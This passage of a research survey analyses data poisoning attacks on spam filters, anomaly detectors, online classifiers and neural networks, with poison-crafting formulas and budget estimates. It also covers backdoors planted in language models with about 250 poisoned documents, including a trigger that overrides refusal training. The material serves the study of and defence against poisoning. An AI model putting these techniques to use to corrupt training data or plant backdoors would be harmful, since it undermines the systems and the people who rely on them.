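The focused attack did not need fewer poison emails than the dictionary attack. Nelson and colleagues used as many as 300 emails, and sometimes more, against a single message in an inbox of 5,000, while 101 dictionary emails were enough to disrupt an inbox of 10,000. In SpamBayes, the number of emails needed to change a word's spam score depends on how often that word already appears in spam and ham, whether the attacker wants to block one message or all of them. That goal determines how many words each email has to contain.

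The focused attack uses much less text. If the target were of average length, all 300 focused emails together would contain fewer words from it than a single dictionary email contains from its list. Each focused email also looks like ordinary spam. The attacker can add irrelevant words to hide which message is the target without weakening the effect on the target's words.

The focused attacker instead needs information about an email that nobody has sent yet. Some emails, such as bids, invoices and automatic notifications, are easy to predict because they reuse the same names and phrases. A personal letter would be much harder to block this way.

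Nelson and colleagues expected the attacks to also work on BogoFilter, which uses a similar learning algorithm, and on the learning component of SpamAssassin. But SpamAssassin combines that component with other checks, so the effect on its final verdict could be small. Attacking a single word can also work on a filter that uses a different statistical model. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) describes an attack on the word "send" in a text-message classifier that took only ten changes to a training set of 979 messages. But that attacker could delete and duplicate existing training messages, which ordinary users usually can't do.

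Spammers may never have used the dictionary attack on a large scale. Justin Mason, the original developer of SpamAssassin, responded to the paper on the SpamBayes mailing list soon after it appeared. In *interesting paper* (Mason, 2008), he wrote that researchers had described a very similar attack four years earlier and that he hadn't seen spammers use it since. He also asked how long the attack emails would have to be and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message.

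Limiting how many words the filter learns from each email would force a dictionary attacker to send many more emails. With a limit of 1,000 words, the attacker would need 90 emails to cover the Usenet list once and 9,000 to use every word 100 times. Those 9,000 emails would almost equal the number in the whole inbox, and so much extra spam would dilute the effect on each word. The limit would do little against a focused attack, because the words of a typical target email fit easily into one attack email. In its discussion of the 2008 experiments, *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes focused attacks as a persistent challenge because of what the attacker knows about the target.

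## How the update rule and the timing set the number of poison points needed

SpamBayes only counts words, so its scores don't depend on the order in which training emails arrive. In many other models, the effect of old examples fades or the update steps get smaller as training goes on. For these models, the number of poison points an attack needs also depends on when the points arrive and how long their effect lasts.

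*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) gives the clearest calculations of how many poison points an attacker needs. They cover an instance-level attack, in which the attacker makes a detector even simpler than SpamBayes accept one chosen input.

### Dragging a running mean

The detector represents each input, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space. It computes the mean of its training points, accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed distance r of the mean, and raises an alarm otherwise. The detector keeps learning from the points it accepts, so the mean moves over time.

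Suppose the target lies three radii from the mean. The detector would reject the target and any poison point close to it. But the attacker can submit a point just inside the boundary, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts this point, the mean moves slightly towards it, and the boundary moves with the mean. The attacker then submits a point just inside the new boundary and repeats this until the target falls inside.

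Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress in radii. If the detector starts with n honest points and remembers everything, it averages n + k points after the k-th poison point. The new point lies one radius from the old mean, so the mean moves by 1/(n + k) of a radius. After i poison points it has moved

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Each poison point moves the mean less than the one before because the detector averages it with more data. If the detector starts with n points, i poison points can move the mean by at most 1/(n + 1) + ... + 1/(n + i) radii. This sum is slightly smaller than ln(1 + i/n), the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Moving the mean by D radii therefore takes at least n(e^D − 1) poison points, a number that grows exponentially with D.

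Many detectors limit their memory to n points so that they can adapt when honest traffic changes. In the simplest version that Kloft and Laskov study, the detector makes room for a new point by removing one point's worth of weight at the current mean. Every poison point then moves the mean by 1/n of a radius, and after i points

D = i/n

If the target is three radii from the mean, the mean has to move two radii before the target reaches the boundary. For n = 1,000 with full memory, the formula gives 1,000 × (e² − 1) = 6,389.06, so the attacker needs at least 6,390 poison points. With a fixed-size memory, 2,000 are enough.

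Other rules for discarding points don't protect the detector either. If it discards a random point, the mean still moves by 1/n on average. A training window that drops the oldest point is even easier to attack. The honest points drop out first, and they lie, on average, at the original mean, D radii behind the current one. Removing one moves the mean further forward, so each step is (1 + D)/n instead of 1/n. In the example, about 1,160 poison points would be enough.

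Kloft and Laskov also tested replacing the stored point nearest to each new one, which preserves variety. In simulations with 100 stored points, the mean still moved in proportion to the number of poison points, and it moved faster when the data had more dimensions. Storing more points slows all these attacks, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the data.

### When honest examples keep arriving

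These results assume that the attacker supplies every new point during the attack. On a busy service, honest users also submit points, which pull the mean back.

Let ν be the share of new points that come from the attacker. In the fixed-size version, each poison point moves the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. Each honest point moves it back by D/n on average, because honest points still centre on the original mean. The expected change per new point is therefore

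(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

The change is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). On average the mean never moves further than this, however long the attack lasts. With a 5% share, the limit is 0.053 radii, far short of a target that requires a move of two radii. Chance variation is very unlikely to make up the difference, because for n = 1,000, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance implies a long-run standard deviation of at most about 0.024 radii.

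The table shows how many poison points an attacker needs to move the mean by different distances when n is 1,000. The first two columns of counts apply when no honest points arrive during the attack, and the last applies when they do.

| Distance the mean must move | Poison points, full memory | Poison points, fixed-size memory | Share of traffic needed, fixed-size memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 198 | 180 | 15% |
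| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Whether the detector discards old data has little effect on the number of poison points needed to reach a target just outside the boundary. For a distant target, the attack needs several times as many points if the detector keeps all its data, and a steady flow of legitimate traffic can prevent the attack altogether.

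Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, who knows the algorithm and the current mean and can place a poison point anywhere inside the boundary. Other assumptions favour the defender. One is that honest points always centre on the same place, although detectors retrain because honest behaviour changes. Another is that the detector learns from every honest point, even one outside the boundary, which Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". In practice, a detector that has moved far enough would start to reject honest points, which would then stop pulling it back.

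They therefore derived a second limit for a detector that rejects such points but also watches its false alarms. If the share of honest points it rejects exceeds α, the operator restores a safe version and pauses learning. The expected displacement then stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For a 5% share of traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this gives 0.058 radii, barely more than before. The proof also assumes that honest points are distributed symmetrically around their mean.

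The attacker would gain less if the boundary for training data were fixed. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, analyse a running mean in which poison points must stay within a set distance of the true mean instead of the current estimate. The average displacement cannot exceed that distance multiplied by the attacker's share of the data, so even an attacker who supplied all the data could move the mean by no more than the set distance.

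Bose and colleagues also calculate worst-case limits on the damage to linear classifiers that update after each example. Their attacker sees every version of the model, adapts to it, and supplies 1% to 5% of the data to raise the classifier's overall error. In tests on pairs of image classes, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the calculated limits. The limits depended heavily on the learning rate and on the regulariser, the term that keeps the weights small. With poorly chosen settings, the same share of poison could do much more damage.

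### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their formulas on 2,950 real web requests and 69 malicious ones from 20 classes of attack. They generated the malicious requests with Metasploit, a toolkit for testing network security. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

In one experiment, the attacker controlled all new traffic, and the detector held 250 training requests, with each new request replacing the nearest stored one. The attacker needed at most about 88 poison requests, or 35% of the number of training requests. The attack progressed about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts. The researchers attribute this to approximations they had to make because not every point in the detector's space corresponds to a real request. They built poison requests by joining pieces of existing ones, which made the poison requests long and conspicuous.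 They suggest hiding the added content in a part of the request that web servers ignore.

The malicious requests were easy targets because they lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The formula for a limited share predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one of the hardest cases, where the predicted threshold was 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

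That is good evidence for the formula in this setting, although it comes from one data set and one malicious request. How practical the attack is depends on the site. One computer might be enough to supply 10% of the requests to a small company's server, but supplying that share on a popular site would be expensive.

### Choosing positions in the stream

The running mean is a simple case of online gradient descent. Each new point moves the mean by a fraction of the distance between them, and this fraction is the learning rate. The learning rate stays at 1/n if the detector stores a fixed number of points, n, and shrinks towards zero if the detector keeps every point.

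Wang and Chaudhuri studied attacks on a linear classifier that learns this way. Their attacker knows the whole stream in advance and may change up to K examples. Every feature must stay between −1 and 1, which rules out extreme values that could wreck the model in a single step. The attacker wants to raise the overall error rate, either of the final model (a semi-online attack) or of all the models along the way (a fully-online attack).

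The attacker first has to work out how changing an early example would affect a later model. Writing G for the attacker's goal, x(i) for the example and w(T) for the final weights, the chain rule gives

∂G/∂x(i) = ∂G/∂w(T) · ∂w(T)/∂w(T−1) · … · ∂w(i+2)/∂w(i+1) · ∂w(i+1)/∂x(i)

The last factor is the example's immediate effect on the weights. The middle factors measure how much of that effect remains after each later update, and the first factor measures how much the remaining change helps the attacker. Many examples share the same middle factors, so the attacker can compute all the gradients in one backward pass through the stream.

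For logistic regression, the classifier in the experiments, each middle factor is

∂w(s+1)/∂w(s) = (1 − λη) I − η p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Here, I is the identity matrix, λ is the strength of the regulariser, η is the learning rate at that step, x is the example that arrives and p is the probability the model gives to its correct label. The first term shrinks every earlier change by the same proportion. The second term removes more of a change that affects features present in the new example. In a spam filter, honest mail would therefore undo the poisoning of common words faster than that of rare ones. This helps an instance-level attacker whose target contains unusual words.

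The appendix to Wang and Chaudhuri's paper gives the shrink factor as 1 − 2λη, but it should be 1 − λη, because the gradient of their stated regulariser, (λ/2)‖w‖², is λw.

The attacker also has to decide which examples to change. There are about 2 × 10^55 ways to choose 40 positions in a stream of 400, far too many to try. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts:

- The Incremental attack repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient and changes it a little, until it has altered K different examples or stops making progress. It is slow and can get stuck on a mediocre solution.
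- The Interval attack changes K consecutive examples. It tries different starting positions and keeps the one that works best.
- The Teach-and-Reinforce attack spends part of the budget on the first examples in the stream and spreads the rest evenly over what follows. It tries several ways of dividing the budget, including spreading all of it evenly.

In all three, the attacker improves the chosen examples by gradient ascent. The error rate changes in jumps and so can't guide this ascent, so the attacker instead trains the model towards a separate set of 200 examples with their labels reversed.

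### What the position experiments found

Wang and Chaudhuri used streams of 400 examples from four data sets: artificial two-dimensional points, handwritten 1s and 7s, photographs of sandals and boots, and the Spambase collection of email. Before each stream, they trained the classifier on separate clean data. They then compared three rules for the learning rate and averaged the accuracy over eight runs.

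The table gives the learning rates for all the data sets except Spambase, where some rates were higher. The last two columns show where the Incremental and Interval attacks made most of their changes on all four data sets.

| Learning rate | First step | Last step | Positions attacked, final model only | Positions attacked, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.005 | 0.005 | End | Start, or spread out |
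| Slow decay (0.1/√t) | 0.1 | 0.005 | End | Start, or spread out |
| Fast decay (0.1/λt, with λ = 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.000625 | Start | Start |

With fast decay, the first update is 400 times as large as the last. Regularisation reduces this advantage, but if later examples make no corrections, the first example still has roughly 230 times as much influence on the final weights as the last. Using the misprinted factor would lower this to about 130, so early examples dominate either way. On Spambase, the step size also fell by a factor of 400, from 0.5 to 0.00125.

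With a constant learning rate, every example has the same immediate effect, but later updates reduce the effect of earlier examples. At a rate of 0.005, regularisation alone halves an example's influence after about 350 more examples. An attacker who cares only about the final model therefore benefits most from submitting poison points late.

It is harder to explain why the attacks concentrated on the end under slow decay, because regularisation alone would give the first example about four times as much influence as the last. The likely reason is that later honest examples correct the effect of earlier poison. If the researchers' code used the misprinted factor, it would also have undervalued early positions. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Interval attack compares the results of complete attacks and also put its poison at the end.

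A fully-online attacker has more reason to start early, because changing the first example can affect all 400 models. The Interval attack placed its changes at the start under every learning rate. The Incremental attack spread its changes more widely on the two image data sets when the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly.

The Incremental and Interval attacks were generally the most effective against the final model, while Teach-and-Reinforce worked best in the fully-online setting, where the attack is judged on every model produced during training. Except on the artificial data, these attacks did more damage than flipping labels or an older method that ignores the order of examples. Fully-online attacks were harder, and classifiers with a fast-decaying learning rate were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that such classifiers depend too heavily on a few early examples.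 They suggest averaging the weights over many steps but didn't test this.

When the researchers recorded which positions the Interval attack chose, it was changing 10% of the stream for the two image data sets, 20% for Spambase and 40% for the artificial data. These budgets are large, so the experiments show where poison has the most effect more clearly than they show how little of it an attacker needs.

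Operators of spam filters also have a reason to avoid fast learning-rate decay, since a filter that hardly learns from new mail can't keep up with new spam. If a filter restarted its learning-rate schedule at every retraining, the attacker would have a new chance each time to place poison points early in the schedule, where they have more influence.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested only attacks on overall accuracy, but the chain-rule calculation also works for an instance-level attack if G measures the loss on one target. They cite a 2017 study by Burkard and Lagesse, who poisoned a data stream so that the final classifier would misclassify an input chosen in advance.

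### Attackers who can't see the future

A real attacker doesn't know what other users will submit in the future. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) examines how much this limits an attacker who sees each example as it arrives, knows the current model, and can alter the example before the model learns from it.

One approach to fully-online attacks treats poisoning as a control problem with unpredictable disturbances. The attacker tries to minimize a total over the whole attack, with later steps counting for less. Each step adds to the total according to how far the model is from the state the attacker wants and how much the attacker changed the example.

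In one method, the attacker uses past examples to simulate what might arrive next and plans a sequence of changes. The attacker makes only the first change, then plans again when the next example arrives. Another method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a general strategy by trial and error before the attack begins.

The simplest test used a program that sorts numbers into two clusters and keeps a running estimate of each cluster's centre. The true centres were −1 and +1, and the estimates started at −2 and +2. The attacker wanted to push them to −3 and +3, further from the true centres. After 500 steps, the attacker's total loss was 3,643 without an attack. A greedy attacker, who minimised only the immediate loss at each step, reduced it to 3,372. Planning reduced it to 1,265 and reinforcement learning to 1,267. An attacker who knew all the future data reduced it to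 1,256, less than 1% better than planning.

The successful attackers did worse at first because they made large changes early, but they then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. The greedy attacker never made those large early changes. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on real data, in five tests on logistic regression and five on clustering. Planning matched the attacker with perfect foresight in all seven tests where the planning horizon was 80 steps. In the other three, the horizon was only 20 steps and planning did worse than reinforcement learning.

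These results make Wang and Chaudhuri's assumption of perfect foresight less important than it looks, at least when new data resemble old data. Both studies also suggest that poisoning early helps when the attacker wants a lasting effect. But Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every example in the stream, including other people's, and penalize only the size of the changes, so their results don't show how many poison points an ordinary user would need. In the experiments, the attacker also aimed for a particular set of weights or cluster centres, not an error on a class or a chosen input.

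### Preparing the model for a later batch

An attacker can also prepare the model before damaging it. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker first makes a series of changes that leave accuracy almost intact but make the model fragile. Training on one more batch, called the trigger batch, then causes a sudden drop in accuracy. The trigger here is a set of training examples, unlike the trigger in a backdoor attack.

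The method relies on an approximation for what one training step does to the loss on ordinary test data:

change in loss ≈ −β (g_test · g_batch)

Here β is the learning rate, g_test is the gradient of the loss on test data and g_batch is the gradient on the new batch. In an unpoisoned model the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so learning from the batch also reduces the loss on test data. During the preparation, the attacker chooses examples that keep the model accurate but gradually make the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that learning from the same batch then increases the loss on test data.

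Pang and colleagues tested this on a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They first trained it on clean data for 20,000 steps of 100 images each. In the version closest to user submissions, the attacker could alter only the images. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Without preparation, a poisoned trigger batch reduced accuracy from 83.4% to 80.5%. With preparation, it reduced accuracy from 81.2% to 70.1%, a drop of 11 percentage points in one step. After preparation, even an unaltered trigger batch reduced accuracy by about four points. Also changing the training algorithm's momentum setting increased the drop to 12 points, but someone who only submits data can't change that setting.

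The paper's most striking result, a fall from 82.09% to 27.66% after a single step, comes from a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker altered the gradients that devices send to the server. Gradients give an attacker far more control than images do, so this result is a poor estimate of what poisoned submissions could achieve.

The attacker also used a large poison budget, altering every image in 1,000 consecutive batches during the preparation. Pang and colleagues calculate that the preparation made up 4.76% of all the data the model had seen, but that share is low because the total includes the long period of clean training beforehand. In a separate image-only test with just 10% of each batch poisoned, the final drop was about six points.

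The attacker must also know the model's current weights and choose or predict the trigger batch in advance. An operator who tested each update before releasing it would notice an 11-point fall, so the attack mainly threatens services that use every update immediately. The cause could still be hard to find, because the batch that triggered the fall may contain no poison points. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, still lists accumulative poisoning as a subject for future research.

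### When the number matters more than the share

In the centroid detector, the number of poison points needed grows in proportion to the size of the memory. In some attacks on language models, the number stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

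When they fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, they again found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poison points needed.

One possible explanation is that honest text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to correct what the model learns about the trigger. In the centroid detector, by contrast, every honest point pulls the mean back. Both patterns appear in SpamBayes, where one attack email can change the score of a word the filter has never seen, but neutralising a common word may take more than a thousand. If this explanation is right, an instance-level attacker with an unusual target may need a fixed number of poison points, while a class-level attacker needs a share of the data. Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors in language models, so their results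 don't establish this for classifiers.

In recent theory, an attacker's power also depends on how long training lasts. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the influence of a fixed share of poisoned data grows as a power of training time. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can poison only a fixed number of training rounds from those who keep poisoning as long as training continues.

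Timing also mattered in the language-model experiments. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. In a test where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, at least 1,700 further steps on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the poison had been spread across the earlier batches, but three test cases were too few to show which arrangement makes the backdoor last longest.

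## Class-level attacks on neural networks

An attacker who knows how a word-counting filter works can tell which words to put in a poison email, and the dictionary attack uses all of them. A neural network has no separate score for each word or pixel, so to damage a whole class, the attacker has to find examples that change many weights at once in ways that help the attack.

Zhao and Lao developed methods for both the supplanter attack, which pushes all inputs towards one class, and the victim attack, which degrades accuracy on one class and spares the rest. In their setting, which resembles incremental training, an operator updates all the weights of a trained network on a small set of new images, some of them from the attacker. The attacker picks the labels and knows at least the network's structure and current weights, which ordinary users of a spam filter would not know.

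### Crafting the poison images

Zhao and Lao found that the obvious supplanter attack, submitting ordinary pictures labelled "airplane", has little effect. They suspected that a picture of a frog also contains traces of other classes, and that a picture with only frog features, labelled "airplane", would broaden the network's airplane class much more.

A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. The attacker starts from a seed image x and changes its pixels to raise the logit of its true class, f_true, and lower the logit of the supplanter class, f_sup:

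x_poison = x − ε · sign(∇(λ f_sup(x) − f_true(x)))

The gradient ∇ shows how each pixel affects the expression in brackets. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, so every pixel changes by the same amount ε. λ sets the weight of the supplanter's logit. The attacker can repeat the step until one of the logits moves the wrong way. The attacker then labels the image with the supplanter class. The method is fast because the attacker doesn't have to retrain the network to evaluate each candidate image. It isn't a clean-label attack, since a human checker would see a frog labelled "airplane".

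To limit the victim attack's side effects on other classes, the attacker takes the same number of images from every class. The attacker alters the victim-class images as described above and gives them a false label. For the remaining images, the attacker strengthens the features of the true class and keeps the correct label, which helps preserve the network's behaviour on the other classes. With ten classes, nine out of ten poison points are correctly labelled.

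### Measuring damage to a class

Overall accuracy can't distinguish these attacks from general damage, so Zhao and Lao defined two other measures. The change-to-target rate is the share of images from other classes that the network newly assigns to the supplanter class. The change-from-target rate is the fall in accuracy on a given class. An attacker targeting a victim class wants this rate to be high for that class and near zero for the others.

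The strongest results in these experiments came from repeatedly updating a network on a single poison image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 74.87% to 6.73%, and the change-to-target rate was 85.6%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate reached 71% or 86%, depending on the seed image. But the attacker supplied the entire update in these tests, which wouldn't happen on a service with many honest users.

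The tests on CIFAR-10 photographs are more realistic. Zhao and Lao updated the network on 1,000 images for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with "airplane" as the supplanter class. Before the attack, the error rate was 18.95%.

| Poison images among the 1,000 | Error rate, ordinary images with false labels | Error rate, crafted images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.65% | 36.38% |
| 300 | 23.05% | 49.53% |
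| 500 | 30.14% | 55.42% |

With 500 crafted images, the change-to-target rate was 57%, which probably overstates the effect by several points. In a test where label flipping left the error rate unchanged at 18.95%, the reported rate was still 10.35%, so the figures seem to include images of actual airplanes, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10.

When there were few crafted images, their number predicted the error rate better than their share of the update did. A hundred crafted images raised the error rate to 36% in an update of 1,000 images and to 38% in an update of 500. Fifty raised it to 24% in an update of 500 and to 22% in an update of 100, where they made up half the images. The pattern did not hold for 200 crafted images, which raised the error rate much more in a smaller update than in a larger one.

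In the victim attack, trucks were the victim class and "airplane" was the false label. With 500 poison images in an update of 1,000, accuracy on trucks fell by 51 percentage points, while no other class lost more than 5.3. Only about 50 of the poison images were mislabelled trucks, so the attack is more practical than its 50% budget suggests. With 100 poison images, about ten of them mislabelled, accuracy on trucks fell by 7.9 points.

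On ImageNet, adding 100 poison images to 1,000 clean ones lowered accuracy on the victim class by 62 points. The damage to other classes was harder to control, perhaps because 100 images can't include one from each of 1,000 classes.

### Changing only the labels

A false "not spam" report changes only a message's label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate made a filter significantly worse at catching spam.

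In Zhao and Lao's comparison tests, false labels did less damage when the images were not also crafted. With roughly 50 false truck labels, accuracy on trucks fell by 8 points when the pictures were unaltered and by 51 when they were crafted. At ten times the learning rate, the drops were 41 and 66 points. An operator who makes large updates to adapt quickly may therefore be vulnerable to users who know nothing about neural networks.

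Label flips that don't target a class do less damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that attackers who have only the training data, including those who flip labels, often fail to reduce the overall accuracy of deep networks. One likely reason is that undirected errors partly cancel out, whereas a spammer's false reports all push the classifier in the same direction.

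Two experiments from 2026 flipped labels in only one class and got very different results. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* tested a small quantum classifier that separates network attacks from benign traffic. Relabelling 5% or 10% of the attack examples as benign had no measurable effect, and the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. It failed abruptly somewhere between 10% and 15%, and all five training runs ended within 0.8 points of the same lower accuracy. If other classifiers behave like this, an operator might see no warning signs until the attacker is close to succeeding.

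In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) attacked a network that identifies vehicles by their sound. Relabelling 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data set) as cars made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. The training set contained only about 182 truck recordings, so the attacker had changed 26% of the class. Adding a backdoor trigger to the recordings made no difference, because the network already misclassified trucks without it.

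Dahme points out that an attack on a rare class hardly affects overall accuracy. Trucks made up 2.7% of the recordings, so if the test data have the same mix, misclassifying every truck would lower any classifier's overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

The 95.7% figure is less reliable. It comes from three training runs of one small network, and another test in the same series supposedly relabelled 192 trucks, more than the training set contained. Overall accuracy also stayed at 87.6%, although misclassifying that many trucks should have lowered it by about 2.6 points. The attacker could edit existing labels, whereas a user who can only add examples would have left all 182 correctly labelled trucks in place.

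### Aiming at part of a class

A subpopulation attack suits a spammer who wants only their own campaign to get through. In the attacks Jagielski and colleagues tested, the attacker chooses a rule, called a filter function, that picks out the inputs to harm. Target damage is the increase in the error rate on those inputs, and collateral damage is the increase on all others. Jagielski and colleagues measured both on inputs the attacker had never seen.

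"Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks" describes two ways to find groups. FeatureMatch uses known attributes, such as age and race in a set of face photographs. With ClusterMatch, which doesn't need known attributes, the attacker trains a substitute network on similar data, represents each example by the outputs of one of the network's inner layers, and uses a standard clustering method to sort the examples into groups (100, for example). Clusters based on the last layer worked best. The five most vulnerable groups in CIFAR-10 had an average target damage of 33 points, compared with 19 when the clusters were based on raw pixels.

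The attacker then submits examples from the chosen group with a false label. The table shows results for ClusterMatch on the five groups that the attack damaged most, when the attacker added one poison point for every group member in the data.

| Data and network | Starting point | Average number of poison points | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | From scratch | 121 | 33 points | 1.4 points |
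| UCI Adult (census records), small network | From scratch | 45 | 34 points | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, large network | Pre-trained | 181 | 62 points | 1.3 points |
| UTKFace (face photographs), large network | Pre-trained | 38 | 39 points | 2.9 points |
| IMDB (film reviews), large language model | Pre-trained | 136 | 13 points | 0.5 points |

In the image and film-review tests, the poison points made up about 0.5% to 1.1% of the training data. The most effective attack used 126 poison points among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and raised the error rate on one group by 74 percentage points.

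These results are for the most vulnerable groups, so an attacker targeting a particular group should expect to do less damage. Knowing the victim's network also helps the attacker. When Jagielski and colleagues built the clusters with a different type of network from the victim's, target damage on the large CIFAR-10 network fell from 62 to 16 points.

The attacks were less precise than the averages suggest because the collateral damage applies to nearly all the data. In the first row of the table, the group makes up about 0.5% of the images, so in 1,000 new images the attack would cause between one and two extra errors inside the group and about 14 outside it. Some of the errors outside the group may just reflect variation between training runs, since accuracy outside the group rose slightly in one of the film-review tests.

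Some groups take far fewer poison points to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* counted how many points it took to make a linear classifier misclassify at least half of a group. When the two classes overlapped heavily, nearly all groups were easy to attack. When the classes were well separated, a group's position mattered more. The best predictor of difficulty was the gap in fit to the clean data between the original classifier and one that misclassifies the group. When that gap is small, few poison points are enough.

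Attacks on security data show a similar pattern, though they sometimes require more poisoned data. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a logistic regression malware detector. At a contamination rate of 15%, the detector missed more than 80% of the selected types of malware, and the attack had little effect on other files.

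The attacker can also choose inputs that don't belong to any class the model knows. Yang and Miller (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, label examples of an unknown class as a known one, so that the model learns to treat them as a subtype of the known class. A spammer might do this by reporting a new kind of spam as legitimate before any honest user has reported it as spam.

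An attack's filter function selects its targets, which can range from a single input to a whole class. The attack's success depends on how similar the targets are as well as how many there are. Jagielski and colleagues used 500 poison points to attack sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images. The model misclassified 13.4% of the images on average when all 30 came from a single cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random members of one class.

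### Why a whole class usually costs more

Suppose a training set of 10,000 examples consists of 100 groups of 100, and the model learns each group separately. An attacker who can change 50 labels controls 0.5% of the data. If the attacker changes 50 labels in one group, half of that group's labels are false. The same number of changes would barely matter if they were spread over all 100 groups. To do equal damage to a class of 50 groups, the attacker would need 2,500 false labels, or 25% of the data.

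Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, use a similar argument, with coins in place of groups. If there are d coins and an attacker may change a share η of all examples, concentrating on one coin lets the attacker control a share of about dη of that coin's examples. In the general theory, d measures how flexible the model is. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that when some rule available to the model fits the honest data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee against an instance-level attacker grows in proportion to dη. When no available rule fits perfectly, Chornomaz and colleagues show that the unavoidable extra error grows roughly as the square root of dη.

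Jagielski and colleagues prove a related result for models that decide group by group. If a training set of n points comes from k groups, there is always an attack with at most n/k poison points that makes the model more likely than not to change its decision on a group. Real networks don't fit this assumption exactly. In experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two poison points for every group member.

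The reported budgets support the argument only in part:

| Attack | Aim | Poison points | Share of data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Lao, supplanter | All classes | 100 | 10% of one update | Error rate rises from 19% to 36% |
| Zhao and Lao, victim | One of ten classes | 500, about 50 mislabelled | 50% of one update | Accuracy on the class falls by 51 points |
| Dahme | One rare class | 48 | 0.5% | Network misclassifies 96% of the class |
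| Jagielski and colleagues | One group | 126 | 0.5% | Error rate on the group rises by 74 points |

Dahme's attack on a whole class used 0.5% of the data, the same share as the attack on a single group. The class was rare, so this share was equal to a quarter of its examples. The difficulty of an attack seems to depend more on how many honest examples there are of the targeted inputs than on whether those inputs form a class. Ham and spam are both large classes in a spam filter, which makes a class-level attack hard. A moderation system with a separate class for a rare type of abuse could be much easier to attack.

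Changing the prediction for a single input can also require flipping many labels. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) estimated how many training labels an attacker must flip to do this to a linear classifier. In one case, flipping two of about 1,400 labels could make the classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation for large data sets, so they calculated upper limits on it. Averaged over many targets, these ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to about 31% for loan applications.

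The 31% is probably far too high. Gupta and colleagues require a linear classifier that fits every label in the poisoned data, so the count includes examples that the classifier would have got wrong without any attack. Linear classifiers often fit loan data badly. The low figure is probably an underestimate. When they flipped the suggested digit labels, about 11 on average, and trained a classifier, the target's classification changed only 17% of the time. An attacker who can only flip labels may need to flip many more than the smallest examples suggest, even for one input.

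### Poisoning a network that has already learned

These results apply most directly to an operator who periodically retrains on the full history. Most of these experiments don't show what happens when an operator keeps updating the same network. Jagielski and colleagues trained the small CIFAR-10 and census networks from scratch. Their other networks started from weights pre-trained on general images or text, but learned the actual task from data that already contained the poison. The tests on the quantum classifier also started from random weights.

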